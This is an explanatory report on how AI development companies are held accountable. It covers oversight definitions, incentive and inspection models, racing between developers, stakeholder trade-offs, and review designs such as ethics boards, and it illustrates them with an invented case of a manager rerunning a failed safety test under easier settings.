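# Accountability and Oversight of AI Development Teams, and How Competing Priorities Are Settled

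## Who AI developers answer to, and what accountability requires

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems work under written guidelines, set by the company or a profession, for building AI without causing harm. They are also under pressure to release products quickly. When a safeguard costs time or money, the two conflict, and someone must decide which takes priority. Accountability and oversight shape this decision. Oversight allows someone other than the person doing the work to learn about it and correct it. Accountability requires people to explain their conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Without either, guidelines constrain only the people who already want to follow them.

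### The development team and its decisions

A development team consists of everyone who decides how to build and release an AI system: researchers, engineers, product managers and testers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) trace how work passes between them in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. One group decides what task the system should learn and collects or selects the data. A second group may then pick the type of model and the training method, often starting from a model another company has already trained. Developers train many versions, compare them on a measure they choose and keep the best. If no version reaches the threshold they set, they go back and try again. After release, another group monitors how the system behaves. Harm can start at any of these points. For example, a dataset that leaves some people out can bias a model, and the later choice among versions can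 make the bias worse.

After testing a model or product, a company makes the launch decision, which is whether to release it or start using it internally. Companies may do this through what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls a deployment decision protocol, a procedure for deciding whether, how and under what conditions to deploy a system. The people who run the tests often don't make the decision. Amazon's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, leaves it to senior leaders, who review reports from the testing team.

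### Stakeholders and what they want

A stakeholder is any person or group with a claim on a decision. Miller (2022), in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects*, uses a broad definition from management theory: anyone who affects an organisation's objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. She reviewed the literature and identified 16 kinds of actor in an AI project and 22 kinds of stakeholder they might have to answer to. A shorter list is enough to show the main conflicts.

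| Stakeholder | What they typically want | What they can do if they do not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A useful, cheap system that does not mislead them or leak their data | Complain, leave, sue |
| Business customers | A reliable product on the agreed date | Cancel the contract |
| Technical staff | Good work, a secure job, sometimes a halt to something they think harmful | Object, resign, go to the press |
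| Managers | Targets met, competitors beaten, no scandal | Set deadlines, promote, dismiss |
| Investors | Growth and a return on their money | Withhold funds, replace directors |
| Governments | Public safety, a strong industry, tools for their own use | Legislate, fine, buy elsewhere |
| Affected public | Not to suffer from systems they never chose to use | Vote, campaign, sue |

These interests conflict most often over timing, because a month's delay to fix a fault protects users and the public but costs investors money, makes a manager miss a target and keeps a customer waiting.

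*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise. The panel judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but placed most responsibility on governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI (models that serve many uses). Saeri and colleagues describe this as a form of moral hazard, in which those who control a risk do not bear the resulting harm. The ratings are opinions and do not measure actual harm. In a smaller survey by Miller, 98 Americans and 50 Germans also ranked governments and the organisations that develop AI as the most accountable.

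### What accountability requires

Much of the writing on AI accountability uses a definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, but its definition also fits companies fairly well. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can question the account and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

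Bovens argues that accountability requires consequences to be at least possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change, but a parliament can use the ombudsman's findings to put pressure on the minister in charge.

Companies and governments often describe transparency or consultation as accountability, but neither is sufficient under Bovens's definition. Publishing test results does not give anyone the job of questioning the company, and stakeholders consulted before a decision have no power to judge it afterwards. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also affects conduct beforehand, because people who expect hard questions later often adjust what they do now. For AI launches, this early effect may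 matter more than the judgement itself, because a company can withdraw a product but cannot always undo the harm.

A developer usually answers to several forums. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. Each asks for different information and applies different criteria, a difficulty he calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a regulator may accept a launch that a professional society condemns.

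Bovens's definition needs two additions before it can serve as a test of real arrangements. First, the forum must have a standard to judge against, which Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), include among seven features of any accountability relation. Second, the forum must be able to judge freely. Bovens's definition allows an engineer's own boss to be the forum, even if the boss wants the launch more than anyone. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), holds that overseers should be both independent, meaning free of undue pressure, and knowledgeable. He admits that the two requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have usually spent years inside it and have friends there.

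Five working questions follow:

1. Who is answerable? Some named person or body must owe the explanation.
2. To what standard? The rule has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a team broke it.
3. Who sees the evidence? A forum cannot question conduct it never hears about.
4. How independent are they? The answer depends on who pays, promotes and can dismiss the people doing the checking.
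5. What can they do about it? They might delay a launch, impose a fine, publish a finding or only write a memo.

An arrangement can satisfy some of these and fail on the rest. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It describes human reviewers whose approval becomes a formality when they have too much to read, and governance committees with no record of having changed a deployment decision. The studies had the least on enforcement and redress, the subject of the fifth question. The designs that companies have adopted or considered tend to focus on the third and fourth questions. For example, the three lines model divides duties among the teams that take risks, a separate risk function and internal audit, and embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company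 with access to its systems.

### The problem of many hands

When many people in a large organisation contribute to a harm in different ways, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for it. Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum among them) restate her argument, the most visible cause of an accident is often far removed from the decision behind it. She found the problem at four levels: no single person in a company controls every development decision, separate groups write separate parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in the link between hardware and code.

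AI increases the number of people involved in making a product. A small firm may build its product on a large company's pre-trained model, which was itself the work of many people. If the product treats some customers unfairly, the large company can say it never intended the model for that use, and the small firm can say nobody warned it.

AI practitioners tend to place part of the responsibility for their systems elsewhere. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, who accepted a share of responsibility for technical choices but assigned much of the rest to legislators, employers, clients, users and the machines themselves. One said, "Accountability doesn't come up in any of our client discussions." The sample is small and the interviews predate today's chatbots, so they are weak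 evidence of how common this view is now. Blaming the machine may have become easier since, as *No One to Blame* (2026) notes that AI agents, systems that act with some independence, may no longer be fully controllable. But holding the system itself accountable does not help those owed an account. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. They therefore have to hold the people who built and released it accountable.

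Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for what they did. Holding the organisation to account spares the forum from working out who did what. Bovens thinks the individual approach is fairer, but it requires the forum to know this, which is hard when many people were involved.

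Thompson argues that forums can hold individuals responsible more than they usually do, because many common excuses fail. If "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excuses one person, it excuses everyone, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for executives. An executive who rewards speed should expect some people to cut corners on safety, even without knowing who will do it or when. Thompson concedes that blaming individuals still falls short of the damage a large organisation can do, so he proposes appointing specific people, before harm occurs, to oversee the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. This makes it clear whom to blame if they neglect the job, though he notes the irony of adding people to solve a problem that comes from having many people involved.

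### A failed test a week before launch

An invented case shows how the five questions work together. A company plans to release a chatbot in seven days. An engineer runs the final safety test, which sends the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests, ten times each. A request counts as a failure if the chatbot complies even once. The company's guideline allows failures on at most 1 per cent of requests. The chatbot fails on 49 of them, or 4.9 per cent.

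The engineer's manager asks for a rerun with one attempt per request, arguing that real users rarely ask ten times. Suppose the chatbot complies on 0.5 per cent of attempts, whatever the request, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure per request then falls from about 4.9 per cent with ten attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰) to 0.5 per cent with one. The rerun therefore produces about five failures, and the chatbot passes unchanged.

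Tests do contain mistakes, and a team sometimes has good reason to ask to repeat a test. The important question is who judges that reason.

Responsibility can be hard to assign when several people contribute to a release. Suppose a manager chooses new settings for a test, an engineer reruns it, and a launch committee signs the release. If the launch form records the test result but not the settings, nobody has to defend the settings. The engineer can also reason that a colleague would have done the rerun anyway.

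The guideline sets a limit of 1 per cent but does not fix the number of attempts, so the manager can follow its wording without meeting a clear standard.

Who sees the evidence? The committee receives one figure, 0.5 per cent, with the word "pass". The first result stays in the engineer's files.

The committee is fairly independent because it is outside the manager's chain of command. The engineer, the only other person who has seen both results, is less independent because the manager reviews their performance.

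The committee can postpone the launch. The engineer can refuse or, at some personal risk, appeal to someone above the manager.

The request succeeds because the third question has no answer. Even if the company named an answerable person and made the committee even more independent, the committee would still approve the launch, because it would see only a passing result. A stricter guideline that fixed the number of attempts would help only if someone outside the manager's team could see that the rerun had broken it. If the testing software instead sent every result and its settings straight to the committee, the committee would see 4.9 per cent followed by 0.5 per cent and ask what had changed. The manager would then have to explain the change, and might have a good explanation.

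Amazon's policy requires the team that tests for dangerous capabilities to tell senior leadership about any evaluation that crosses the company's threshold. The report goes to the head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Read literally, the rule covers a first result even if a second one looks better, but it relies on the testing team to make the report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon only 10 per cent on a separate criterion, whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

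Sharing the evidence would not settle the matter in every company. If the committee answered to the manager, or could only offer advice, the chatbot might launch even after both results were shared. The company would then lack a good answer to the fourth or fifth question.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether real arrangements hold up under this sort of pressure comes from several sources. Theory can predict what a manager or inspector would do given certain incentives, but not how common those incentives are. Company documents record promises. Interviews and surveys capture what staff experience, though people with something to lose hold back, and Orr and Davis found participants often reluctant to discuss their own systems. Experiments can isolate a single cause, usually with lower stakes than a real launch. Case records capture real decisions involving real money, but mostly those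 that went wrong and became public. Outside inspectors see internal material on terms the company helped set. Courts can compel testimony, but often long after the event and only where a law applies. Strong studies are scarce. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated 28 of their 122 studies as high quality, and most of the others were simulations or conceptual work.

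## Theory of incentives, inspection and competing priorities

In the invented chatbot case, a manager with a deadline asked for an easier rerun of a test that the chatbot had failed. Four models from economics and management research bear on AI development and help explain why a manager might do this and what could prevent it. They concern how a company pays its staff, how likely someone is to catch a skipped test, what rival developers do, and how managers weigh one stakeholder against another. Only the model of rivalry is about AI, while the others come from the study of ordinary firms and of crime and treat people mostly as responding to gains and losses. Many AI developers also act from a conviction that they should prevent harm, whatever they earn. A penalty might even weaken that conviction by making a duty seem like a matter of gain and loss. Each model therefore needs to be reconsidered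 with conviction taken into account.

### Paying for work that is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a bonus for teachers whose pupils score well on tests of basic skills. Critics expect teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing. An engineer who must finish a chatbot quickly and also test it carefully is in a similar position. It is harder to see how carefully the engineer tested than whether the work was on time, because a test may find nothing either when the chatbot is safe or when the testing was careless.

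In a simple version of the model, the worker's pay is

pay = fixed sum + b₁ × measured speed + b₂ × measured safety

The worker chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks. The employer sees only a measure of each task, which contains random error, and the worker dislikes pay that varies with luck. For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, however it is divided between the tasks. The worker then puts all their effort into the task with the higher pay rate, b.

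Suppose an engineer will happily work 40 hours a week without a bonus. After that, the cost to the engineer of one more hour rises by 2 dollars with every hour worked. The company pays a bonus of 10 dollars for each hour's worth of measured speed and nothing for safety. The engineer works 45 hours, the point where another hour would cost as much as it earns, and spends all 45 on new features. Suppose the release is worth 10 dollars to the company times the hours of feature work times the hours of testing. The bonus then adds five hours of work but leaves the release worthless, because no time goes to testing. On flat pay the engineer would work 40 hours, would not mind how they were divided, and could agree to spend 20 on each task, which would make the release worth 4,000 dollars.

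Adding a bonus of 9 dollars for measured safety would change nothing, since 10 is still more than 9. Only equal rates leave the engineer willing to do both tasks. But if nobody can measure testing at all, b₂ has to be zero, because a payment tied to a meaningless number would only make the engineer's pay more random. Equal rates then require b₁ to be zero too, even if the company can measure speed perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and hard on the owner. Commercial construction contracts, where the buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, often do.

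The case for flat pay is weaker if the two tasks help each other. Good tests may save an engineer hours of repairs later, for example. If the worker does some testing unprompted and does not mind risk, the best bonus for speed is

b₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more speed and a little more testing are worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how quickly testing becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much extra speed work adds to that burden. With B₁ at 10, B₂ at 8 and C₂₂ at 1, a C₁₂ of 0.5 gives a speed bonus of 6. If speed work makes testing easier, so that C₁₂ is −0.5, the bonus rises to 14. Whether a speed bonus harms safety therefore depends on how much speed work and testing compete for an engineer's time, which probably varies with the kind of testing. Tests that catch ordinary bugs help the team ship, while sending a chatbot 1,000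 dangerous requests mostly does not.

Another remedy is to give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and many small tasks, and find that each task should have one owner. Rewarding someone for a task exposes them to luck in its measurement, and with two owners the employer would have to compensate both for that risk. One worker should take the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. For an AI company, this suggests paying feature engineers bonuses for speed and a separate testing team nearly flat salaries. Sole ownership also eases the problem of many hands, since one person is responsible if a test is skipped.

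The paper warns that its model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. A worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed. Much of AI safety is similarly hard to separate out, because it depends on how the feature engineers collect data and write code before any tester sees the result. The model also gives the tester no power. Even if a tester is on flat pay, their manager may have a speed bonus and ask for a rerun.

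This model already allows for conviction, up to a point. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work enough to do some of it without a bonus, which is why flat pay does not lead to idleness. Suppose the engineer also cares about safety, and values an hour of testing 6 dollars more than an hour of feature work. The engineer would keep testing if offered a speed bonus of 5 dollars per hour of feature work, but would stop if offered 10. Under flat pay, even a mild preference for safety is enough to keep the engineer testing. Conviction therefore strengthens the argument for flat pay, and companies whose staff care about safety have the most to lose from a large speed bonus. The model leaves out the possibility that the bonus itself makes the engineer care less about safety, which would make matters worse.

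### Inspection and penalties

Flat pay and separate jobs help an employer who wants the testing done. Sometimes the manager, or the whole company, gains from skipping it, and then someone else has to check. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other: people do it if they expect to gain more than they could from using their time differently. If Y is what the offence brings in, p the chance of conviction, f the penalty and U the value a person places on money, the expected value of the offence is

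p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A risk-neutral person expects to gain Y − p × f from breaking a rule, where Y is the benefit, p is the chance of detection and f is the penalty. The penalty deters them if p × f is greater than Y. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer 20,000 dollars. The penalty must be above 200,000 dollars to deter the developer if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, but only above 40,000 dollars if it is 50 per cent.

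Deterrence depends on the overall chance that an offence leads to a penalty, which combines the chances at every step in between. Suppose an auditor looks at half of all releases, detects 40 per cent of the skipped tests in them, and persuades the company to act on half of those findings. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If the testing software kept a record that nobody could edit, the auditor might find every skipped test in the releases examined. The overall chance would then rise to 25 per cent, and the necessary penalty would fall from 200,000 dollars to 80,000. In the chatbot case, the committee saw only the passing result, so the chance was close to zero and no realistic penalty would have deterred the manager.

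It also matters who pays the fine. If the manager collects a bonus for an early launch and the company pays the fine, the manager's own expected penalty, p × f, is zero. The fine needed to deter the company may also be large. If launching a month early is worth 50 million dollars and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the fine must exceed 500 million dollars.

Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the penalty to match, because catching people is expensive and fines cost society very little. He also gives reasons why this may fail. People with experience of the courts generally say that certainty deters more than severity, which in his framework means that offenders, on balance, like risk. A small chance of a large penalty then deters them less than a larger chance of a proportionally smaller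 one. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty seems excessive. Companies probably have the same problem, since few managers would dismiss a good engineer over one missing test.

Becker's calculation takes the chance of detection as given, but *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) treats crime as a game in which both offenders and police choose what to do. For example, suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1,000 dollars in staff time, and catching a skipped test is worth 5,000. If developers skip fewer than 20 per cent of tests, inspections cost more than they return, so the inspector stops and developers skip more. If they skip more than 20 per cent, the inspector checks everything and they stop skipping. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, developers skip exactly 20 per cent of tests.

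The rate of skipping does not depend on the penalty. If the penalty rises from 40,000 dollars to 200,000, the inspector can keep developers indifferent between complying and skipping by checking 10 per cent of releases instead of 50 per cent. Inspections fall and skipping stays at 20 per cent. Reducing skipping requires a change in the inspector's incentives. If an inspection cost 500 dollars, for example, the skipping rate would be 10 per cent. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion with two models that were more elaborate.

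The result depends on both sides choosing at once. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses an inspector who moves first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. With a penalty of 40,000 dollars, an inspector who commits to checking 51 per cent of releases makes skipping unprofitable. Severity then matters again, because a penalty of 200,000 dollars lowers the required rate to 11 per cent. The commitment is hard to keep, because once developers comply, the inspector finds nothing and inspection looks like a good place to save money. Software that checks every release would avoid this problem. *Does Punishment Matter*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game using findings mainly from the United Kingdom, also concludes that severity can affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law.

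Inspectors also have limited time. An evaluator who can examine two of a company's ten releases has at most a 20 per cent chance of catching one skipped test, and less if developers can guess which two. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the longest an inspector can take to find a violation and still serve the purpose of the agreement. For a dangerous AI system that anyone can copy, the critical time may end on the day of release. An auditor who finds the skipped test six months later can still impose a penalty, but too late to prevent the harm.

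Becker allows for moral conviction. He lists a person's willingness to break the law among the influences on offending, and notes that education could make people more law-abiding. If skipping a test would trouble a manager as much as losing 15,000 dollars, the expected penalty only has to exceed the remaining 5,000 dollars of the gain. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, that means a penalty above 50,000 dollars, a quarter of the earlier figure.

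He treats this willingness as separate from the penalty, but the two may interact. Suppose another manager would feel a skipped test as a loss of 25,000 dollars, and so runs it without any threat. The company then introduces a fine of 100,000 dollars with a 10 per cent chance of detection, which adds 10,000 to the expected cost of skipping. If the manager comes to see the fine as the price of skipping, and the sense of duty shrinks from 25,000 to 5,000, the total is only 15,000. That is less than the 20,000 gained by skipping, so the manager stops testing. A penalty backfires in this way when it reduces the sense of duty by more than it adds in expected cost. Small or rarely enforced fines are the most likely to backfire because they add so little. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens. In the meantime, there is some reason to spend on detection before raising penalties, since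 a complete record of test results gives the committee something to ask about without putting a price on skipping a test.

### A race between developers

Even a company that pays its testers well and inspects itself honestly faces pressure from competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams choose when they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

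A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, suppose both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning in place of the rival is worth s × e, or 0.5, so the gain is 0.005. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is also 0.005. The two balance, so neither team has a reason to move. In general the teams settle at

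s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 40% |

A race between AI development teams becomes more dangerous as the number of teams and the enmity between them increase. It is safer when skill matters more to the outcome, because teams then gain little by cutting corners.

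The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish their models' test scores, so the assumptions that produce a higher risk look closer to the truth.

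The information in the model is what rivals know about capability. An inspector who sees one company's safety results in confidence tells its rivals nothing, so the model does not count against showing test results to outsiders in this way.

Reducing the number of developers can increase the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from five teams to two raises the chance of disaster from about 1.3 per cent to 3 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner is more likely to be weak with two teams than with five.

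The model has no regulator or customers, and its race has a single finish line. Real companies release one AI system after another, and a bad failure can drive away buyers of the next, so they have a reason to be careful that the model leaves out. Safety work can also improve a product, not just slow a team down. The exact percentages therefore mean little. The more useful result is that teams can end up taking risks that all of them would prefer to avoid.

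That result holds even though every team in the model regards a disaster as the worst outcome. Teams cut safety because they also mind losing. Some convictions make this worse. For example, a team that believes only it can be trusted with powerful AI has a high e. With two teams and μ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent.

A team might also refuse on principle to cut safety at all. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows from their assumptions. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, suppose one holds its safety level at 1 while the other stays at 0.5. The careful team now wins 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 50, and the chance of disaster falls only to about 44 per cent. The chance of disaster falls further if the rival knows about the refusal beforehand and believes it. The rival is then likely to win anyway,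 so it has more to lose from a failure and less reason to hurry. Its best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, which brings the chance of disaster down to about 12 per cent. The careful team could then improve its own payoff by dropping to about 0.7, so the promise works only if the team cannot easily take it back. Penalties for breaking the promise could help even if they weakened the team's conviction somewhat, because the rival needs to believe the promise and cannot see the team's motives.

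### Weights and minimums

Managers inside a company face the pressure of the race as one of several competing claims. R. Edward Freeman, an American management scholar, set out stakeholder theory in a 1984 book, arguing that managers should attend to every stakeholder in the broad sense that Miller used. The economist Michael Jensen objected in a 2002 article, *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, that a manager who has to serve several goals, with no rule for trading one against another, can justify almost any decision and so is accountable for none. His alternative keeps much of stakeholder theory but settles every trade-off by one criterion, the long-run value of the firm.

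Suppose a company scores three options for a chatbot from 0 to 10 on how well they serve customers, investors and public safety.

| Option | Customers | Investors | Public safety | Total, equal weights | Total, safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Delay | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Cancel | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 22 |

With equal weights the company launches, but it delays once the weight on safety passes 1.5 and cancels above about 3.3. This supports Jensen's objection, because a manager who picks the weight after seeing the scores can defend any of the three options. The objection is weaker if someone else fixed the weight in writing beforehand. A board or auditor can then judge the manager against that weight, and the manager can be held accountable for several goals at once.

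Jensen's criterion would make the decision clear, but the public's interests would matter only through their effect on the firm. If the investors' column already includes the lawsuits and lost customers that a harmful chatbot would bring, the company launches, 9 against 6. Protecting the public then depends on someone who can lower that 9, such as an inspector who makes the expected fine large enough.

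Weights allow a large enough commercial gain to make up for any loss of safety, whereas a minimum safety score does not. Suppose the company rejects any option that scores below 6 on safety and then adds up the scores with equal weights. Launching is ruled out and delay beats cancelling by 19 to 12, so the company delays, as it would with double weight on safety. Now suppose a rival announces a similar chatbot, and the scores for delay drop to 4 for customers and 4 for investors. With safety counted twice, launching wins by 24 to 22. With the minimum, the company still delays.

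Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason to prefer fixed rules in such cases. They argue that when an employer cannot measure and reward good work, restricting what the worker may do is a substitute, and that forbidding something is easier than monitoring how much of it people do. Many offices ban personal phone calls for this reason, though a few calls would do no harm. Similarly, anyone can check whether a team broke a rule against launching without a full test, but it is much harder to check whether a manager gave safety enough weight. A minimum also avoids having to decide whether one point for investors is worth the same as one point for the public.

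A minimum safety score also has drawbacks. It may block an option that scores 5.9 on safety and 10 on everything else. Among options that meet the minimum, a less safe one can still win. For example, a shorter delay scoring 6 on safety and 8 on the other two criteria would beat the original delay by 22 to 19. A minimum also gives managers a strong reason to try to raise the score itself, as the manager in the chatbot case did by asking for the rerun. Weighting has the same problem. If safety counts twice, a manager who raises the launch's safety score from 3 to 5 brings its total to 28, against 26 for delay.

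Managers' convictions do not remove the need for either rule. One manager may care about safety and weigh it heavily without being told to, while another may believe just as sincerely that the chatbot will help sick people and should launch at once. Without a written rule, the outcome depends on who is in charge at the time. But a minimum can weaken conviction if staff who used to ask whether a product was safe begin to ask only whether it scored 6. A company could reduce that danger by making the minimum a condition for discussing a launch, so that staff still have to argue that the product is safe enough.

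Whoever sets the weights or the minimum therefore makes most of the decision, and whoever assigns the scores makes much of the rest. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed in 1997 that managers give priority to stakeholders according to three attributes: power over the firm, the legitimacy of their claim and its urgency. The theory describes managers' priorities without endorsing them. Managers at the organising committees of two large sporting events did tend to give more attention to stakeholders with more of the attributes. In the week before a launch, a large customer with a contract and an investor waiting for results both have all three. The people whom the chatbot might harm have a legitimate claim but little power, and their claim becomes urgent only after something goes wrong. If managers set the weights that week, they will probably give public safety too little weight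 without noticing. Fixing a minimum months earlier helps, unless the same managers can lower it when a rival moves first, as some AI companies have lowered theirs.

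## Reviewers, risk officers and internal auditors: the proposed designs

A company that sets a minimum safety score in advance still needs someone who gains little from an early launch to apply it. That person could be on the product team, on a committee, in a separate risk department or in an audit unit that reports to the board. The designs differ mainly in who receives that person's findings and who can delay a launch.

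| Design | Who does the checking | Who they report to | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in a product team | Responsible AI staff | The product manager, in the simplest version | Can persuade the manager or appeal |
| Internal review committee | Employees from several departments | Senior managers | Can block it if company rules allow, until managers change the rules |
| External ethics board | Outsiders under contract | No manager, if the contract protects them | Can block it if the contract makes their votes binding |
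| Risk function | Chief risk officer and staff | The chief executive and the board | Can object, but the chief executive usually decides |
| Internal audit | Chief audit executive and staff | The board | None directly, but the board can act on the findings |

### Reviewers in product teams

Responsible AI staff are employees whose job is to find and reduce harms from their company's AI products, such as unfairness or privacy loss. A reviewer who joins a product team attends its meetings, reads its plans, suggests tests and raises problems with the product manager. The main advantage is that the reviewer can catch problems early. A flawed dataset, for example, is much easier to replace before training than afterwards.

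Early review also gives ethical objections a better chance of succeeding. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several ideas for AI products before their companies had invested in any of them. Ethical risks often took precedence in the discussion, and the practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of them. A company loses much less by dropping an idea than by cancelling a finished product, so this result is weak evidence of what happens the week before a launch. The paper also notes that teams often sidestep ethical concerns when timelines are tight.

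Many companies also have a central group that supports the reviewers. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), which examined several semi-independent business units, found that central groups often supply toolkits, templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. Local teams interpreted the same principles differently. They were more likely to use tools built into the software they used every day.

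This design gives the reviewer no vote. The manager can reject the reviewer's advice, hold important meetings without them, or assign them other work.

### Committees and ethics boards

A committee can make the decision instead of the manager. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a process in which a project team submits a proposal, and people with different expertise review it and send back guidance. They may also approve the project and monitor it. Adobe and Sony have set up such committees. Some firms give a central team wider duties, including choosing which AI projects to pursue and staffing them. This gives the team early influence, but it later reviews projects that it chose itself.

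*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices for a company that wants a standing body to promote ethical conduct. Such a board might review releases, check risk assessments, interpret the company's principles, advise the directors or hear from whistleblowers. Members who are employees find information more easily because they know the organisation. But senior managers can disband the board, and members who oppose a profitable launch have little protection.

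An external board is a separate legal body with a contract. One example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a company, and the company hires the board's members. In 2023 the Oversight Board was the only ethics board that could bind the company it oversaw, and that power covered content moderation, not the launch of AI models.

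A company can defy even a binding vote. At worst, it pays for breaking the contract, so it may launch anyway if a month's head start is worth more than the payment. Members without legal power can still publish their objections or resign. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the firm announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

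Voting rules can also decide the outcome. Suppose five members of a ten-member board oppose a launch, two support it and three are away. If blocking a launch takes a majority of all members, the board needs six votes and the launch goes ahead. If it takes a majority of those present, four votes are enough and the board blocks it. A company could also require a majority in favour of each launch, so that absences would delay products instead of letting them through.

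A board also needs to meet often enough to keep up with launches. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, whereas *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major AI models come out about every 110 days. A board that meets every six months would miss some launches unless it could call a meeting itself. Schuett and colleagues also concede that most ethics boards duplicate work that others do, and that other teams may check less carefully if they rely on the board.

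*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies the committee design to models that a company uses internally, perhaps before any release. A team of technical and governance staff would examine the proposed use and report to an oversight board, which would make the final decision. The paper favors outside experts as board members because employees have stronger conflicts of interest.

### The three lines model

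The three lines model gives people continuing duties, whereas a committee acts when someone brings it a proposal. The model spread through banking and other industries after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how it would work in an AI company.

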